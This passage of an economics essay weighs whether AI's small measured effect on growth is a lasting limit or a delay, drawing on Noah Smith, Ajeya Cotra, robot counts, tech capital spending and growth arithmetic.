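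Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) finds that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this gap between use and results. But profit is an imperfect measure of what AI achieves, because if every firm in an industry cuts its costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers.

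### Smith's puzzle

Noah Smith writes in Noahpinion that AGI is "certainly here", and he is puzzled that so little has changed. He says AI threatened mathematicians' work before truck drivers' work, and that long-distance trucking employs slightly more people than it did ten years ago. People still drive to work, sit at a computer and collect a pay cheque. He describes recent productivity growth as fairly good but not amazing.

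One explanation Smith considers is that people are already near the limit of some mental abilities, as Chollet suggests. Smith says the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but would sound like a fairly smart man when discussing where to have lunch. Perhaps nobody can be much better than that at choosing lunch. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, instead blames a shortage of facts. In his view, a better reasoner can fill in the space between known facts more quickly, but still has to go out and look for new ones. Even if Chollet and Sosin are right, Smith sees three reasons to expect large gains.

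Smith's first reason is that people can build more machine intelligence whenever they like. The number of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling, but anyone with enough money can build another data centre. Robots could expand the supply of physical labour in the same way, and better batteries have made them more practical. They can also be very small, because a data centre the size of a football field could control a robot the size of an ant. Smith expects something like another industrial revolution, though not infinite growth. This revolution would require building the robots, but not AI that is cleverer than people.

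The second reason is that some skills have never been written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says no single person knows how Zeiss does it, because the knowledge is spread across its workforce in many small tricks. China's lead in refining rare earths rests on similar tricks built up over four decades. A rival refinery could fit its plant with sensors and its workers with cameras and gloves that record what they do. AI could then suggest improvements, try them, and keep the ones that worked.

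But the rival can't learn the tricks by recording workers who don't know them. It would have to rediscover them by trial and error, and each trial would take time, chemicals and the use of a plant. AI might still cut forty years to ten by choosing better trials and learning more from each. Companies like Zeiss could use the same methods to stay ahead, and they would start with better data.

Smith's third reason is the most speculative. For decades, researchers looked for simple laws of human language and found few. Then AI learned to produce fluent language without anyone knowing quite how. Smith suspects that other parts of the world follow similar "cloud laws", regular enough for a machine to use but too complicated for a person to understand or explain. Candidates include turbulence, the hot gases in a fusion reactor, and perhaps economies. If he is right, a group of people with notebooks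 couldn't match AI at finding these laws, because they would have to put each pattern into words to share it.

Such patterns were unusually easy to find in language, though, because people had already written and stored trillions of words for their own reasons, and AI companies could collect them cheaply. Nobody has trillions of records of fusion experiments. In some fields, researchers would need to collect years of measurements before AI could find a pattern.

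### A lasting limit or a delay

All three of Smith's reasons involve building or measuring things first, which suggests that the puzzle may only be a delay. The history of electricity offers some support. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the steam engine had been and left everything else alone. They gained much more later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. The change took decades, partly because owners didn't want to tear down buildings that still worked.

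On this reading, firms today are like factories that had replaced the steam engine with electric motors but had not yet reorganised their work. They use AI to write code faster but keep the same meetings, approvals and customers. On the other reading, reorganisation will bring some gains, but regulation, people's tastes and the slowness of physical work will keep growth close to its past rate. Both readings fit the evidence so far.

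| | If the limit lasts | If it is a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics | Each new job needs its own data and safety record, and robot numbers grow steadily | Robots learn new jobs from a few examples and help to build more robots, so numbers grow faster each year |
| Factory building | A new plant takes about as long to plan, approve and build as it does now | Each generation of plants takes less time than the last |
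| Growth | About 2% a year in rich countries, even with superhuman AI | Well above 2% within a few years of capable, cheap robots |

Cotra expects a fairly short delay before AI can run its own physical production. She told 80,000 Hours that AI will probably outdo the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. She thinks people could build the first robots for it, and that maybe within a year or a couple of years, AI systems could be running the factories that make their own chips, repairing the machines and gathering the raw materials. She is very uncertain about how hard this will be, but robotics seems to her to be advancing quickly, for the same reasons that chatbots did.

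The comparison with chatbots may make robotics look too easy, because a chatbot can fail one time in a hundred and still be useful, but a robot that drops patients that often can't. People who expect slow change have usually been right about machines that have to work in homes and on streets.

The latest figures don't yet show Cotra's loop. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9% more than the year before. At that rate, reaching a billion would take about 62 years, compared with less than eight if the number doubled every year. A growth rate that kept rising would be an early sign that she was right, especially if robots were doing more of the work of making robots.

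Spending on buildings and equipment has risen much faster. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. This shows that companies can quickly increase physical investment by a large amount when they expect AI to pay. But the money hires human builders and buys chips from existing factories, so it isn't evidence that intelligence has made construction faster. Better evidence would be a shorter time between breaking ground on a data center and switching it on.

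Economic growth would probably be one of the last measures to show a rapid expansion of robot production. Suppose robots built by other robots produced 0.1% of the economy's output, and that their output doubled every year. They would add about 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.2 in the second and 0.4 in the third, which economists would have trouble noticing. In the fifth year they would add 1.6 points, nearly as much as all other growth in a rich country. Several more years of normal growth would therefore be consistent with either a short delay or a lasting limit on AI's economic impact, unless robot numbers and building times had also stayed flat.
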